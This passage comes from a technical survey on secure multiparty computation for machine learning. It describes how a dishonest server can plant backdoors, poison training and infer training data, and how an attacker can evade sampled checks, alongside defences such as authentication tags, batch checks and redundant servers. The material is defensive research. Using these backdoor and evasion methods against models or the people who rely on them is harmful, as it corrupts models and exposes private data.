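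In **gradient scaling**, the server falsifies the probability P. If the server adds 100 to P, F becomes 99.5 and the gradient becomes (199, 99.5). If the label had been 0 instead, F would have been 100.5 and the gradient (201, 100.5). The hidden label makes almost no difference, and either gradient pushes the model strongly towards class 0 for this example. Subtracting 100 would push it towards class 1. The server can choose the class, but it can't deliberately choose the wrong one because it doesn't know the label.

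**Gradient zeroing** removes an example from a training step. In logistic regression, the server would have to make the prediction P equal the label y, and Jagielski and colleagues found no way to do this without knowing the label. In a neural network, the server can force every ReLU to return 0, which sets the whole gradient to zero except the part for the last layer's biases. In an SVM, it can force the error term to zero.

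### Backdoors

A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Attackers usually plant backdoors by inserting altered records into the training data. A dishonest server can instead use gradient shifting to add the gradient that such records would have produced, without changing the data.

That gradient depends on the current weights, which the server can't see. Jagielski and colleagues got around this with parameter transfer. The server trains a reference model on its own similar data, calculates the poisoned gradient from that model's weights and adds it to the real training run. This works for logistic regression because two models trained on similar data end up with similar weights.

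Neural networks don't have this property. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so a gradient from one may be meaningless in the other. For neural networks, the researchers used neuron override, in which the server takes control of a single neuron. It adds δ − cμ to the neuron's incoming weights, where δ is the direction of the trigger, μ is the average of some ordinary records and c sets the balance between them. An input with the trigger lines up with δ and switches the neuron on. An ordinary input resembles μ, so subtracting cμ tends to keep the neuron off. The server also adds a large weight from this neuron to the class it wants the model to choose.

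The researchers tested both methods on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and on two tabular datasets, Texas (hospital records) and Purchase (shopping records). The trigger was a value of 1 in the first feature, and the attack succeeded if the model then classified an input from class 0 as class 1. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Model and data | Accuracy, honest training | Accuracy, tampered training | Backdoor success |
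|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 83% | 99.96% |
| Logistic regression, Texas | 61% | 61% | 100% |
| Logistic regression, Purchase | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Two-layer network, Fashion-MNIST | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Two-layer network, Texas | 58% | 57% | 100% |
| Two-layer network, Purchase | 55% | 51% | 100% |

In honestly trained models, the trigger worked at most 1% of the time. Parameter transfer also let the server make logistic regression misclassify five test records of its choice. This attack succeeded every time on all three datasets and lowered average accuracy by at most 2.3 points.

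The attacker doesn't need to know the order of the training data, because the shift doesn't depend on which record the servers are processing. The model's accuracy would rarely reveal the attack. Even the drop from 55% to 51% on Purchase could go unnoticed, because the parties see only the finished model. To learn that honest training would have reached 55%, they would have to train the model again, and the same server could tamper with the second run too.

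Inspecting the weights might help in some cases. Neuron override, for example, leaves one neuron with an unusually strong connection to one class, which an expert could perhaps spot if the parties opened the model. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, in a large class of networks, a trainer with full control can plant backdoors that are undetectable even to someone who has all the weights. A dishonest MPC server has much less control, so it is unclear whether it could hide a backdoor equally well.

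### Finding out whose records the model saw

Membership inference is an attempt to decide whether a given record was in the training data. If all the records come from one clinic, a positive answer reveals that the person was a patient there. Records that don't fit the general pattern, such as mislabelled ones, are easiest to detect because a model has to learn them individually.

Gradient scaling lets a dishonest server make any record look mislabelled. While the servers process the record, the dishonest one pushes the model hard towards predicting class 0, which is probably the wrong label if there are many classes. After training, the attacker checks whether the model assigns class 0 an unusually high probability for that record, compared with untampered models that the attacker trained on its own data.

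The table gives the share of true members that the attacker identified while wrongly accusing only 0.1% of non-members.

| Model and data | Honest training | With gradient scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Fashion-MNIST | 0.18% | 4.8% |
| Logistic regression, Texas | 3.0% | 76.0% |
| Logistic regression, Purchase | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Two-layer network, Fashion-MNIST | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Two-layer network, Texas | 0.8% | 46.6% |
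| Two-layer network, Purchase | 0.4% | 6.0% |

For logistic regression on Texas, this means an attacker with a list of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members would identify about 760 members and wrongly flag about one non-member. The effect varies a lot between datasets. On Purchase, scaling only slightly more than doubled the success rate for logistic regression, and the attacker still missed over 95% of members.

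Accuracy fell by zero to two points on Fashion-MNIST and by eight points on average for the Purchase network. The attacker can reduce this loss by scaling less, but it then identifies fewer members. It can expose records without knowing the data order, but to target a particular person it has to know when that person's record comes up in training.

### Reconstructing a training image

In logistic regression, the weight gradient is a multiple of the example, so with a large enough F, one update can replace the weights with a scaled copy of that example.

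In the earlier example, suppose the server adds 10,000 to the probability and the update subtracts a tenth of the gradient. The weights go from (0.5, −1) to about (−1,999, −1,001). The old weights are too small to have much effect, so the new ones are almost exactly in the ratio 2 to 1, the same as the example's features, (2, 1). Anyone who sees the new weights can recover the example by rescaling them.

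Jagielski and colleagues tried this on Fashion-MNIST with a factor of 10,000, targeting a random image in the last batch of training. In logistic regression, they read the image from the weights for class 0. In the neural network, they checked the weights of a few neurons until they found one containing a recognisable image. Over ten trials for each model, the average pixel was off by 1.7% of the brightness range for logistic regression and 3.6% for the network. The recovered images looked nearly identical to the originals.

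The attack reduced the model's accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes, so any test would reveal that something had gone wrong. As with membership inference, an attacker who doesn't know the order of the data can't choose whose record it gets. Jagielski and colleagues think an attacker might still use the attack if it valued the information more than its reputation.

If the parties open the weights before running the test, the attacker already has the image when the others discover the damage. If they follow Escudero and colleagues' plan and test the model while it is still in secret shares, they can discard it before the attacker sees anything. The plan is less useful against membership inference, because a model that has lost a point or two of accuracy would probably pass.

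Both privacy attacks require some access to the finished model. A server that holds only shares of the model learns nothing from the tampering. But if the model is available as a service, the server's operator could test membership by querying it as a customer.

### Lowering accuracy for one party's population

Organisations often pool data so that the model works well for all their populations. A dishonest server can undermine this by cancelling out one party's contribution. Jagielski and colleagues simulated five parties, each with 1,000 census records from a different US state, and attacked California's. They either zeroed the gradients of the Californian records or used scaling to push those records towards a fixed class.

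| Model and attack | Accuracy for California | Average accuracy for the other states |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, scaling | 74.8% → 67.3% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Neural network, scaling | 72.4% → 65.2% | 73.7% → 71.0% |
| Neural network, zeroing | 75% → 71.4% | 76% → 73.1% |

Scaling hurt California about three times as much as the other states. With zeroing, California lost 3.6 points and the others lost 2.9, a small difference for an attack meant to single out one party.

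These attacks are also easier to notice than a backdoor, because accuracy falls for everyone and the targeted party can measure the loss on its own records. The server must know the order of the data to recognise when a Californian record comes up. It may well know the order if the owners submit their records one after another and nobody shuffles them.

### Amplifying poisoned records

A dishonest server can also collude with someone who contributes data. The accomplice submits a few deliberately mislabelled records, and the server uses gradient scaling to give them more influence. The accomplice also tells the server the records' labels, so the server knows which way to skew the training.

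The researchers targeted five test records and added two to ten mislabelled records for each, deliberately too few to work well alone. With scaling, the attack's success rate against logistic regression rose from 4% to 72% on Fashion-MNIST, from 8% to 100% on Texas and from 0% to 72% on Purchase. The model's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of that achieved by honest training.

The attack damaged neural networks more visibly. On Fashion-MNIST, attack success rose from 36% to 52%, but accuracy fell from 86% with honest training to 75%. On Purchase, success rose from 36% to 90% while accuracy fell from 55% to 41%. The attack on a network was closest to hidden on Texas, where success rose from 28% to 94% and accuracy fell from 59% to 56%. Scaling up poisoned records to create a general backdoor produced inaccurate models, probably because a backdoor requires more poisoned records.

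This attack requires the server to know when training reaches the planted records, but not the order of other parties' records.

### From simulation to real systems

Jagielski and colleagues trained their models in the clear rather than inside an MPC system, using a program that imitated MPC's approximations and inserted errors at the corresponding steps. The experiments therefore show how these errors affect a model. The claim that a server can introduce them rests on the established theory of additive attacks, which supports it well for the protocols the researchers considered.

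The simulator also used ordinary floating-point numbers, whereas MPC systems use fixed-point. The researchers expect this to make little difference, and they suspect that truncation would give attackers more opportunities to tamper. The large errors are unlikely to be an obstacle, because a factor of 10,000 fits easily into the 64-bit numbers that many systems use.

The attacks' effect on larger models is less certain, because the experiments covered only logistic regression and small networks. Jagielski and colleagues expect the attacks to generalise, and note that research on private training mostly uses very small models because larger ones require too much computation. Neuron override seems the least certain to work on larger models. In a deep network, the server would probably have to take over a chain of neurons, one in each layer, without knowing what the layers in between compute.

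Fine-tuning, in which a company adapts an existing network to new data, could make the attack easier. If the starting network is public, the attacker knows the initial weights and can fine-tune a copy on its own data. Jagielski and colleagues mention fine-tuning as an exception to the rule that gradients don't transfer between networks, but did not test it.

The attacker also had excellent data. For Texas and Purchase, the researchers gave it 20,000 records from the same source as the 20,000 in the training set. A rival hospital might have comparable data, but a cloud company that only rents out one of the servers might not. Parameter transfer and membership inference would probably both work less well with poorer data.

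### Cheaper defences and their limits

Malicious-secure training would stop all of these attacks. Because it is expensive, Jagielski and colleagues also looked for something cheaper.

Protecting the sigmoid or softmax may be enough to stop gradient scaling. In one private training system, softmax took less than 1% of the computing time, so a malicious-secure version of that step alone would add little to the total. The protection works because a genuine probability P always lies between 0 and 1, so F = P − y can't be positive when the label y is 1 or negative when it is 0. Even if the server falsifies the score, the update can't push the model away from the true label. This would block amplified poisoning and membership inference by scaling. It would not stop gradient shifting, which happens in a later multiplication, or gradient zeroing in a neural network, which acts on the ReLUs. Jagielski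 and colleagues caution that attackers might also adapt.

Gradient shifting involves many separate errors, so the honest parties could catch it by checking a random sample of the multiplications. If they check a fraction α and the server introduces p errors, the server escapes detection with probability (1 − α)ᵖ. The backdoor attacks on Fashion-MNIST changed about 1.5 million multiplications. If the honest parties checked one in 50,000, the server's chance of escaping detection would be less than one in a trillion.

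An attacker could evade detection by making fewer errors. With 1,500 instead of 1.5 million, it would escape the same check about 97% of the time, and the parties would have to examine nearly 2% of all multiplications to restore the original protection. Jagielski and colleagues believe that attacks with far fewer errors are likely to work. They also didn't know how to build a protocol that checks only some multiplications. The simple designs they considered either saved no work or let the server learn in advance which multiplications would be checked.

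Spot checks of training are easier outside MPC. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) studied model owners who outsource training to computing providers. Verifying 10% of the training steps substantially suppressed backdoors without making the model less useful. A checker there can repeat a step and compare the results, but under MPC no single party sees the data, so repeating a step takes another secure computation.

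The reputation argument would be stronger for protocols with a built-in chance of detecting cheating. *ECHO* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents such protocols for three servers, with a detection probability of, for example, 50%, and applies them to private machine learning. A company that fears exposure would then have a reason not to plant a backdoor. The honest parties may still need to prove what happened. According to *Calling Out Cheaters*, the basic form of covert security lets them detect cheating but not convince an outsider such as a judge, so the paper proposes adding a certificate that the honest parties can publish.

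## Protocols that detect cheating and what they cost

Under covert security, a cheater has a fair chance of escaping detection. Maliciously secure protocols make that chance negligible, usually by attaching a secret tag to every shared number or by having several servers do the same work. The overhead has fallen considerably since 2021, but it still depends on who might cheat and how many parties take part.

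### Tags on secret-shared numbers

To detect additive attacks, the parties hold shares of a tag αx, called a message authentication code (MAC), alongside their shares of each secret x. The key α is random, and no potential cheater knows it. Anyone who changes x must also change the tag to match to avoid detection.

Suppose the parties compute modulo 17, α is 7 and x is 5. The tag is 35, which is 1 modulo 17. A cheating party adds 3 to its share of x, so x becomes 8. The correct tag for 8 is 56, which is 5 modulo 17, so the cheater also has to add 4 to its share of the tag. The cheater can't calculate that 4, which is 3α modulo 17, without knowing α.

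A cheater who shifts x by ε and the tag by δ passes the check only if δ = αε. If the modulus is a prime p, exactly one value of α satisfies this equation for any nonzero ε, so the cheater succeeds with probability 1/p. With a 40-bit prime, this probability is roughly one in a trillion.

Additions need no extra messages, because the tags of x and y add up to the tag of x + y. In a Beaver multiplication, the parties check the masked values they open. To check an opened value d, each party multiplies d by its share of α and subtracts its share of d's tag. The results add up to zero if d is genuine. The parties commit to their results before revealing them, so nobody can pick a number that makes the total zero. They can postpone all these checks until just before they open the output.

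Many systems compute modulo a power of two because processors do this naturally, but this makes simple tags weak. Suppose a cheater working modulo 16 shifts x by 8. The tag has to change by 8α, which is 0 if α is even and 8 if α is odd, so the cheater can guess the right change half the time. The odds are the same for a shift of 2⁶³ modulo 2⁶⁴.

Fang and colleagues describe a remedy by Cramer and others. To protect k-bit values, the parties compute modulo 2ᵏ⁺ˢ and treat only the last k bits as the value. To change those bits undetected, a cheater must guess at least s bits of α, which succeeds with probability at most 2⁻ˢ. For 64-bit values and s = 40, every number grows to 104 bits and no longer fits in a standard processor word. Fang and colleagues ran their tests with 32-bit numbers, so their timings may not include the extra computation that larger numbers require.

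### Checking multiplications

Tags on their own can't expose a Beaver triple that was wrong from the start. If c = ab + ε, the tag correctly authenticates the wrong number, and any product made with the triple is off by ε. The parties can test a triple by sacrificing another one. They take two triples, (a, b, c) and (f, g, h), and pick a random number t. They open ρ = ta − f and σ = b − g, and then compute

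tc − h − σf − ρg − σρ.

The check value is zero if both triples are correct. If c is off by ε and h by η, it is tε − η. Because the parties choose t after they have fixed the triples, a bad pair passes with probability at most 1/p. The parties then discard the second triple, because using both would leak information through the opened values. This check therefore at least doubles the number of triples they must prepare.

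It is also possible to check many multiplications together. Suppose the errors in n multiplications are ε₁ to εₙ, all of which should be zero. The parties pick a random number χ and test whether

χε₁ + χ²ε₂ + … + χⁿεₙ = 0.

If any error is nonzero, at most n values of χ satisfy this equation, so the cheater escapes with probability at most n/p. For a million multiplications and a 61-bit prime, this bound is less than one in a trillion. The test covers every multiplication, so making only a few errors does not help a cheater escape, although it would if the parties checked only a random sample.

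Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Conan*, use a batch check to catch a malicious server during private inference. The client chooses a secret key Δ. For each number x that the server uses, the server holds a tag M and the client holds a random number K, where M = K + Δx. Suppose the server claims that z = xy. The client can compute KₓKᵧ − Δ²z, which equals

MₓMᵧ − Δ(Mᵧx + Mₓy) + Δ²(xy − z).

If the claim is true, the last term is zero. The server has MₓMᵧ and the expression in the first brackets, so it can send both, hidden by fresh random masks, for the client to check the equation. If the claim is false, the server would have to guess Δ to make the equation hold. Chen and colleagues put the chance of passing with false results at (n + 2)/p for a batch of n.

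### Servers that check each other

When most of the servers are honest, they can catch errors by comparing copies. In three-server replicated sharing, two servers hold each piece of a secret, so if one reveals a false piece, it won't match the other's copy. This check doesn't protect the multiplication step, because only one server holds both pieces needed for a term such as x₁y₂, and no other server can recompute it.

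A fourth server closes this gap. The data owner splits each secret into four pieces and gives each server a different three of them. For each term xᵢyⱼ, at least two servers then have the pieces needed to compute it. One sends the result, another sends a short fingerprint of it, and the recipient checks that they match.

Fantastic Four and Tetrad are four-server protocols that use this kind of redundancy to resist one malicious server, but the guarantee fails if two servers collude. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* that most protocols for private deep learning support at most four participants, and that the three- and four-party ones with an honest majority tolerate one corrupted party. Helix is designed to provide malicious security for larger groups. An organiser may find it harder to recruit a fourth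 operator who is independent of the other three than to pay for the extra computation.

### Stopping, finding the cheater, or finishing anyway

Most maliciously secure protocols offer only security with abort. A failed tag check shows that someone cheated, but with three or more parties it doesn't show who, because the check adds everyone's numbers together. The cheater can stay anonymous and ruin the next attempt too.

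To identify the cheater, the parties need separate evidence about each of them. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) gives each server's share its own commitment, a value that hides the share but prevents anyone from swapping in a different one. The other servers can update the commitment as the computation proceeds. If a server later sends a share that doesn't match its commitment, everyone can see which server cheated.

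Their protocol can also finish the computation after someone cheats, a property called robustness. This requires a third party that follows the rules. The servers hold encrypted copies of each other's shares, and when the third party confirms an accusation, it publishes the key to the copy of the cheater's share. The honest servers decrypt that share and continue. With three servers, this works if only one cheats. If two cheat, the protocol aborts, because revealing both their shares would let the remaining server combine them with its own and read the private inputs.

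On a small neural network, the robust protocol took 0.227 seconds per inference, about 63 times as long as the 0.0036 seconds for SPDZ, a standard protocol that provides security with abort. Recovering from a cheater and finishing with two servers took 0.211 seconds, slightly less than a run with three honest servers. These are average online times for inputs processed in batches, so a single request processed on its own could take longer.

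Four-server protocols with at most one malicious server can identify an honest server without identifying the cheater. If a recipient reports that the result from one server doesn't match the fingerprint from another, one of those three must be cheating, so the fourth is honest. The others could send it all their inputs and let it finish the computation alone, but it would then see the private data, which the data owners may find worse than an abort.

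Fairness, a weaker guarantee than robustness, means that either every party gets the output or none does. Security with abort doesn't provide this. Asterisk, a 2024 protocol, achieves fairness even if all but one of the parties are malicious, provided that a separate helper follows the rules and colludes with nobody.

*Efficient Private Inference Based on Helper-Assisted Malicious Security Dishonest Majority MPC* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adapts Asterisk to neural networks. The helper knows the random masks in the computation, so it can prepare products of masks without a resource-intensive protocol. The other parties know the masked values, so the ban on collusion is essential. The helper and a single dishonest party could together unmask everything.

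Wang, Dong and colleagues compared their system with MD-SONIC, which resists the same malicious parties without a helper. They used AlexNet, an image classifier, with full-size photographs:

| Online cost | With helper | MD-SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Time, local network (10 Gbit/s, 1 ms delay) | 61.9 s | 324.3 s |
| Time, wide-area network (100 Mbit/s, 100 ms delay) | 108.4 s | 344.4 s |
| Data per party | 590 MB | 34 MB |

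The helper system was three to five times faster but sent 17 times as much data. Part of the speedup comes from replacing ReLU with a polynomial rather than from the helper. This replacement requires extra network layers to keep the polynomial's inputs in a narrow range.

### Protection against malicious clients

Private inference protocols can be more efficient if they guard against cheating by only one party. Muse, SIMC, SIMC 2.0 and CRISP protect the server from a malicious client but assume that the server follows the protocol. The server keeps the tag key and checks the client's shares before it releases the last piece of the answer. If the client shifts an activation, the protocol aborts before the client gets a score, which defeats the weight-stealing attacks.

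Muse was the first of these systems. Xu and colleagues reported that it required at least 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi. Nearly 99% of Muse's communication came from layers such as ReLU, where the parties used a communication-heavy multiplication protocol to produce tags for the results.

*SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) produces the tags with less communication. A garbled circuit already gives the client a secret key for each output bit, and the server can use those keys to encrypt the matching pieces of the tag. With typical settings, the formulas from Xu and colleagues give about 190 kilobytes per ReLU in Muse and 4 kilobytes in SIMC, in addition to the garbled circuit.

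In SIMC 2.0, Xu and colleagues made the garbled circuit smaller by using it only to determine the sign of the ReLU's input. A lighter protocol does the multiplication that completes the ReLU. They also sped up the encrypted matrix multiplications.

CRISP, by Fang and colleagues, replaces garbled circuits with function secret sharing. Each party receives a key that represents its share of a comparison function. The parties open the masked value v + r, and each applies its key to get a share of ReLU(v). A second pair of keys gives them shares of the tag. For 32-bit numbers, each ReLU needs only 64 bits of online communication. Either a trusted dealer creates the keys beforehand, or the parties generate them with another maliciously secure protocol, which would add to the preparation work.

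CRISP also saves work in the matrix multiplications by updating a value and its tag in a single multiplication. Its encryption scheme can handle complex numbers, so the client puts the value x in the real part and the tag αx in the imaginary part. Multiplying by the weights W then turns x + iαx into Wx + iαWx. The scheme introduces small rounding errors, which an implementation has to remove reliably before checking the tag because the check requires exact equality.

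### Protection against malicious servers

A dishonest server might save money by using a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Ordinary malicious security doesn't prevent this, since a server can follow the protocol correctly with a bad model as its input. The client also has to test the model's quality.

*Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lets the client detect cheating by checking the answers to a mixed batch of queries. The client makes several copies of each query, adds public samples whose correct labels it knows, and shuffles everything. It then runs an ordinary semi-honest protocol on the whole batch. The client can detect a poor model from wrong answers on the public samples and tampering from different answers to copies of the same query.

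To falsify one answer without being caught, the server has to change all copies of that query in the same way and leave everything else unchanged. With 512 queries and five copies of each, the batch contains 2,560 copies. A server that picks five of them at random has about a one in 1.8 trillion chance of choosing all five copies of the same query, before counting the public samples. With only 32 queries, the chance rises to about one in 26 million, so a client with few queries needs more copies of each.

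The test for model quality is less precise. If a model is right 90% of the time, its score on 100 known samples will typically vary by about three percentage points, so the client could easily miss a small drop in quality. A server might also train a model that takes less compute to run to do well on popular public datasets.

Chen and colleagues also warn that a malicious server can sometimes steal the client's input while returning answers that look correct, so checking only the answers would not detect the theft. Fusion's security therefore depends on the underlying protocol keeping inputs private even when the server deviates from it.

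In Conan, the server commits to its model. It then proves that this model reaches the promised accuracy on test data chosen by the client, using a zero-knowledge proof that reveals nothing else about the weights. Later predictions must use the committed weights, and the batch check described above catches a server that uses different ones. Chen and colleagues assume that the client follows the protocol, so Conan doesn't replace Muse or its successors.

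The table gives the main results for these two-party systems. Each figure compares a system with the baseline in the third column.

| System | Who may cheat | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Client | Delphi (semi-honest) | At least 15 times the computation and communication |
| SIMC | Client | Muse, on Muse's benchmarks | Up to 11.4 times faster, 23–29 times less communication |
| SIMC 2.0 | Client | SIMC, on image networks such as AlexNet and ResNet | 2.3–4.3 times faster |
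| CRISP | Client | SIMC, on two small image networks over a local network | 1.5–1.8 times faster online, 3.5–16 times less communication |
| Fusion | Server | CrypTFlow2 (semi-honest), ResNet-50, 512 queries, wide-area network | 1.18 times faster, 2.64 times less communication |
| Conan | Server | General-purpose malicious protocols | Up to 67 times less computation, up to 163 times less communication |

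These results aren't enough to rank the protocols, because Fang and colleagues compared CRISP with SIMC rather than SIMC 2.0. The reported speed-up of SIMC 2.0 over SIMC is larger than CRISP's, but it was measured on different networks. On a seven-layer network, CRISP took 22.4 seconds online and sent 136 megabytes, compared with 34.5 seconds and 2,244 megabytes for SIMC. The test ran on a single computer, and sending less data would probably matter more over a slow connection.

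Fusion processes five copies of every query, so it does at least five times as much work as the semi-honest protocol inside it. It can still outperform CrypTFlow2, a semi-honest system, presumably because its internal protocol is faster. A company that already runs that faster protocol would have to do about five times as much work if it switched to Fusion.

### Language models under malicious security

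In *Mosformer* (2025), Cheng, Xia and colleagues ran two small language models, BERT-base and GPT-2 base (each a little over 100 million parameters), on three servers, one of which may be malicious. The servers use function secret sharing for comparisons and table lookups, verify the keys in advance and do redundant work online to catch false results. Cheng and colleagues report that their comparison protocol is up to 7.9 times faster on a local network than one by Li and others, which outperforms Fantastic Four.

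They also built a version without the checks, so their results directly show the overhead of malicious security. The table covers BERT-base with 128 tokens of input. The local network ran at 5 Gbit/s with a delay of 0.4 milliseconds, and the wide-area network at 400 Mbit/s with 40 milliseconds. The figures for PUMA, an earlier three-server system with semi-honest security, come from its own paper.

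| | PUMA | Mosformer, semi-honest | Mosformer, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local network, online | 44 s | 11 s | 26 s |
| Local network, offline | none | 64 s | 109 s |
| Wide-area network, online | 444 s | 93 s | 226 s |
| Wide-area network, offline | none | 832 s | 1,342 s |
| Total data | 10.6 GB | 41.6 GB | 72.0 GB |

The checks made the online phase 2.4 times slower on both the local and wide-area networks. For GPT-2 with 64 tokens, the slowdown was 3.0 times on the local network and 2.7 times on the wide-area network.

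Cheng and colleagues' claim that the malicious version is comparable to or faster than earlier semi-honest systems is true only of the online phase. With preparation included, one BERT inference took 26 minutes over the wide-area network, compared with about seven for PUMA. The servers can prepare when they are idle, but a busy service would have to keep producing fresh material for new requests.

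Larger models have run with weaker guarantees. According to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026), PUMA was the first system to evaluate a model with 7 billion parameters. It took about five minutes per generated token with three semi-honest servers. Most evaluations of cryptographic inference still use models no larger than BERT, according to the same survey.

Two systems from 2026 come closer to protecting large models. One is *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a maliciously secure framework for large language models, with measured speeds up to 18.9 times those of frameworks such as MP-SPDZ and MD-ML. This speed-up doesn't establish that a large model has run from start to finish.

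*Maverick* (2026) describes a way for a client to hand a model's matrix multiplications to a server and verify the results. Using this method, a laptop ran Llama 4, a model with 400 billion parameters, at 7–15 tokens per second, and a desktop computer ran it at 24–33. In those tests, the client checked the server's work but did not hide its input. Maverick can also hide the input, with extra overhead. But Llama 4's weights are public, so the server doesn't need to keep the model secret from the client.

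As of late 2026, the largest language models documented to run end to end under malicious security, with both the input and the weights hidden, appear to be about the size of BERT-base and GPT-2 base. Cheng and colleagues say that running modern large language models under cryptography is currently impractical.

### What a successful check leaves open

A valid tag shows that nobody changed a number after its owner shared it, but not that the number was true. Nor does it limit what the correct output reveals. Chen and colleagues treat model extraction through ordinary queries as outside the scope of all secure two-party inference, whether or not the client is malicious.

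Cheaters can also disrupt a computation by deliberately failing a check. A client that triggers an abort in private inference mostly harms itself, but in private training, one dishonest server could wait until the last hour of a long run and then send a bad share, forcing the others to discard everything. If the protocol can't identify the cheater, the same server can do this again. Checking at regular intervals would limit the lost work, and contracts might help if the parties can narrow down the suspects.

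An abort can leak information if it depends on a secret. Suppose a malicious server prepares a garbled circuit and offers the client two keys for one of the client's input bits, as usual, but replaces the key for 1 with junk. The client can evaluate the circuit if the bit is 0 but aborts if it is 1, so the server learns the bit. Conan avoids this by reversing the roles, so that the client prepares the circuit and the untrusted server evaluates it.

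The basic tag check doesn't leak in this way. If a cheater shifts x by ε and its tag by δ, the check produces αε − δ, which doesn't depend on x. Other parts of a protocol can still create a selective abort, so some designs test for it separately. Fang and colleagues left such a test out of CRISP. They argue that the attack would require all the values in a layer to be zero, which is very unlikely, and that any false input would make the final check fail anyway. The second argument holds only if the check fails regardless of the hidden values. Otherwise, the client could learn about the model from whether the protocol aborts.

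## Rounding and comparison protocols that leak or fail

Tags and redundant servers protect a computation from a party that changes a number, but rounding can make a private computation go wrong even when every party follows the protocol. The parties have to truncate after every fixed-point multiplication. Without truncation, multiplying a number with 13 fractional bits by one weight after another would produce 26 fractional bits, then 39, then 52, and after the fourth multiplication the fraction alone would no longer fit into 64 bits.

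Floating-point numbers would avoid the problem, but they are very slow under MPC. Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle note in *SoK*, a 2025 comparison of truncation methods, that the best protocol for adding two floating-point numbers takes 49 rounds of messages, whereas fixed-point addition takes none. Designers have therefore looked for efficient ways to truncate fixed-point numbers. The most efficient methods occasionally return a wildly wrong result. They can also reveal the direction of rounding, and some let a cheating server shift a value unnoticed.

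### Truncating each share separately

SecureML, a two-party system that Mohassel and Zhang published in 2017, lets each party truncate its own share without sending a message. To drop two bits, the first party divides its share by 4 and discards the remainder. The second party negates its share, does the same division, and negates the result. The table shows this for the secret 20 modulo 256, where the answer should be 5.

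| Step | Shares 100 and 176 | Shares 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First party divides its share by 4 | 25 | 2 |
| Second party negates its share | 80 | 246 |
| Second party divides by 4 | 20 | 61 |
| Second party negates again | 236 | 195 |
| Sum modulo 256 | 5 | 197 |

With the first pair of shares, the second party's negated share is 80 and the first party's share is 20 + 80 = 100. Dividing both by 4 and subtracting gives 25 − 20 = 5. With the second pair, the negated share is 246 and the first party's share is 20 + 246 = 266, which wraps around to 10. Wrapping removes 256 from the first party's share, so the result after division is −59 (197 modulo 256), which is 64 too low.

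The same thing happens whenever the negated share lies between 236 and 255, which covers 20 of the 256 equally likely sharings, or about 8%.

In general, truncating a secret x modulo 2ⁿ fails with probability |x|/2ⁿ. Modulo 2⁶⁴, truncating the secret 20 would fail about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. *MaSTer*, by Zbudila, Pohle and colleagues, bounds this probability at no more than 2ᵐ⁺¹⁻ⁿ for secrets between −2ᵐ and 2ᵐ. The risk halves with each extra bit in the modulus and doubles with each extra bit in the secret. When the parties drop k bits, a failure shifts the result by 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

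The method also makes a much smaller error when the secret, unlike 20, is not a multiple of 4. For example, 22 divided by 4 is 5.5, but the parties get 6 if the first share leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, and 5 otherwise. The two results are equally likely. For 21, which divided by 4 is 5.25, they get 6 a quarter of the time and 5 otherwise. Apart from the rare failures, the result is therefore correct on average.

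This random rounding seems to do little harm to a model. In *Curl*, Santos, Mouris and colleagues cite 28 experiments by Keller and Sun that compared it with rounding to the nearest integer. Random rounding gave better accuracy in 13 experiments, nearest rounding did in 13, and the two methods tied in 2.

SecureML's truncation method does not extend directly to three shares. Two random shares of a small secret nearly always add up to slightly more than the modulus, so the parties can assume that the sum wraps around once, and the second party's negation corrects for it. The sum of three shares is close to either one or two times the modulus, with about equal probability, and no party can tell which from its own share.

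ABY3, a three-server framework by Mohassel and Rindal from 2018, offers two ways around this. In the first, a server that holds two of the three shares adds them together, leaving two shares. Two servers then truncate these as in SecureML and distribute new shares of the result. This method is secure only if all servers follow the protocol.

ABY3's second method also works against a malicious server. The servers prepare in advance shares of a random number r and of its truncated version. They open x + r, truncate it in public and subtract the truncated r. With x = 20 and r = 200, they open 220, divide it by 4 to get 55, and subtract 50, which leaves 5. The method fails for the same 20 values of r as before, because x + r wraps around.

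### What the rounding reveals

*Efficient 3PC for Binary Circuits with Application to Maliciously-Secure DNN Inference* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2023) mainly presents a faster three-party protocol, but it also reports a hidden security problem in many of the truncation protocols then in use. The result of truncation depends on the same randomness that hides the input, so a party may know more about the rounding than it should.

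In the ideal world, the trusted party truncates 22 by dividing it by 4 and tossing a coin to choose between 5 and 6. It then distributes fresh shares of the result, which reveal nothing about the coin toss. In SecureML, the first party's share determines which way the result is rounded. The result rounds up exactly when the secret's remainder after division by 4 is larger than the share's remainder.

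Suppose the first party holds the share 101 and knows that the secret is 22. The remainders are 1 and 2, so the result is 6. The party can also work out that the other share is 177 and that the other party will truncate it to 237.

A simulator has to invent the first party's share without knowing the outcome of the trusted party's coin flip, so the remainder of that share will often contradict the result. The protocol therefore fails the standard definition of security, which requires the simulated view to be consistent with the honest parties' outputs.

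The gap is easy to miss because each message looks harmless on its own. *CrypTen* (2021), which presents a machine-learning library for MPC, argues for security on the grounds that an adversary sees only a masked value that looks like uniform random noise. This is correct, but it leaves out how the noise relates to the rounding. Automated tests of MPC libraries can detect this kind of dependence.

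How much the leak matters depends on what else the party learns. If the secret and the result both stay hidden, the party's share is a random number and reveals nothing. If the party already knows the secret, it learns only whether the last digit went up or down.

The party learns something new about the secret if the truncated result becomes public. Suppose the result is 6. If an independent coin toss decided the rounding, the secret could be any number from 21 to 27, but the party with the share 101 can narrow this down to 22, 23, 24 or 25. In a system with 13 fractional bits, the extra information concerns differences smaller than 1/8,192, which would rarely reveal anything about a person.

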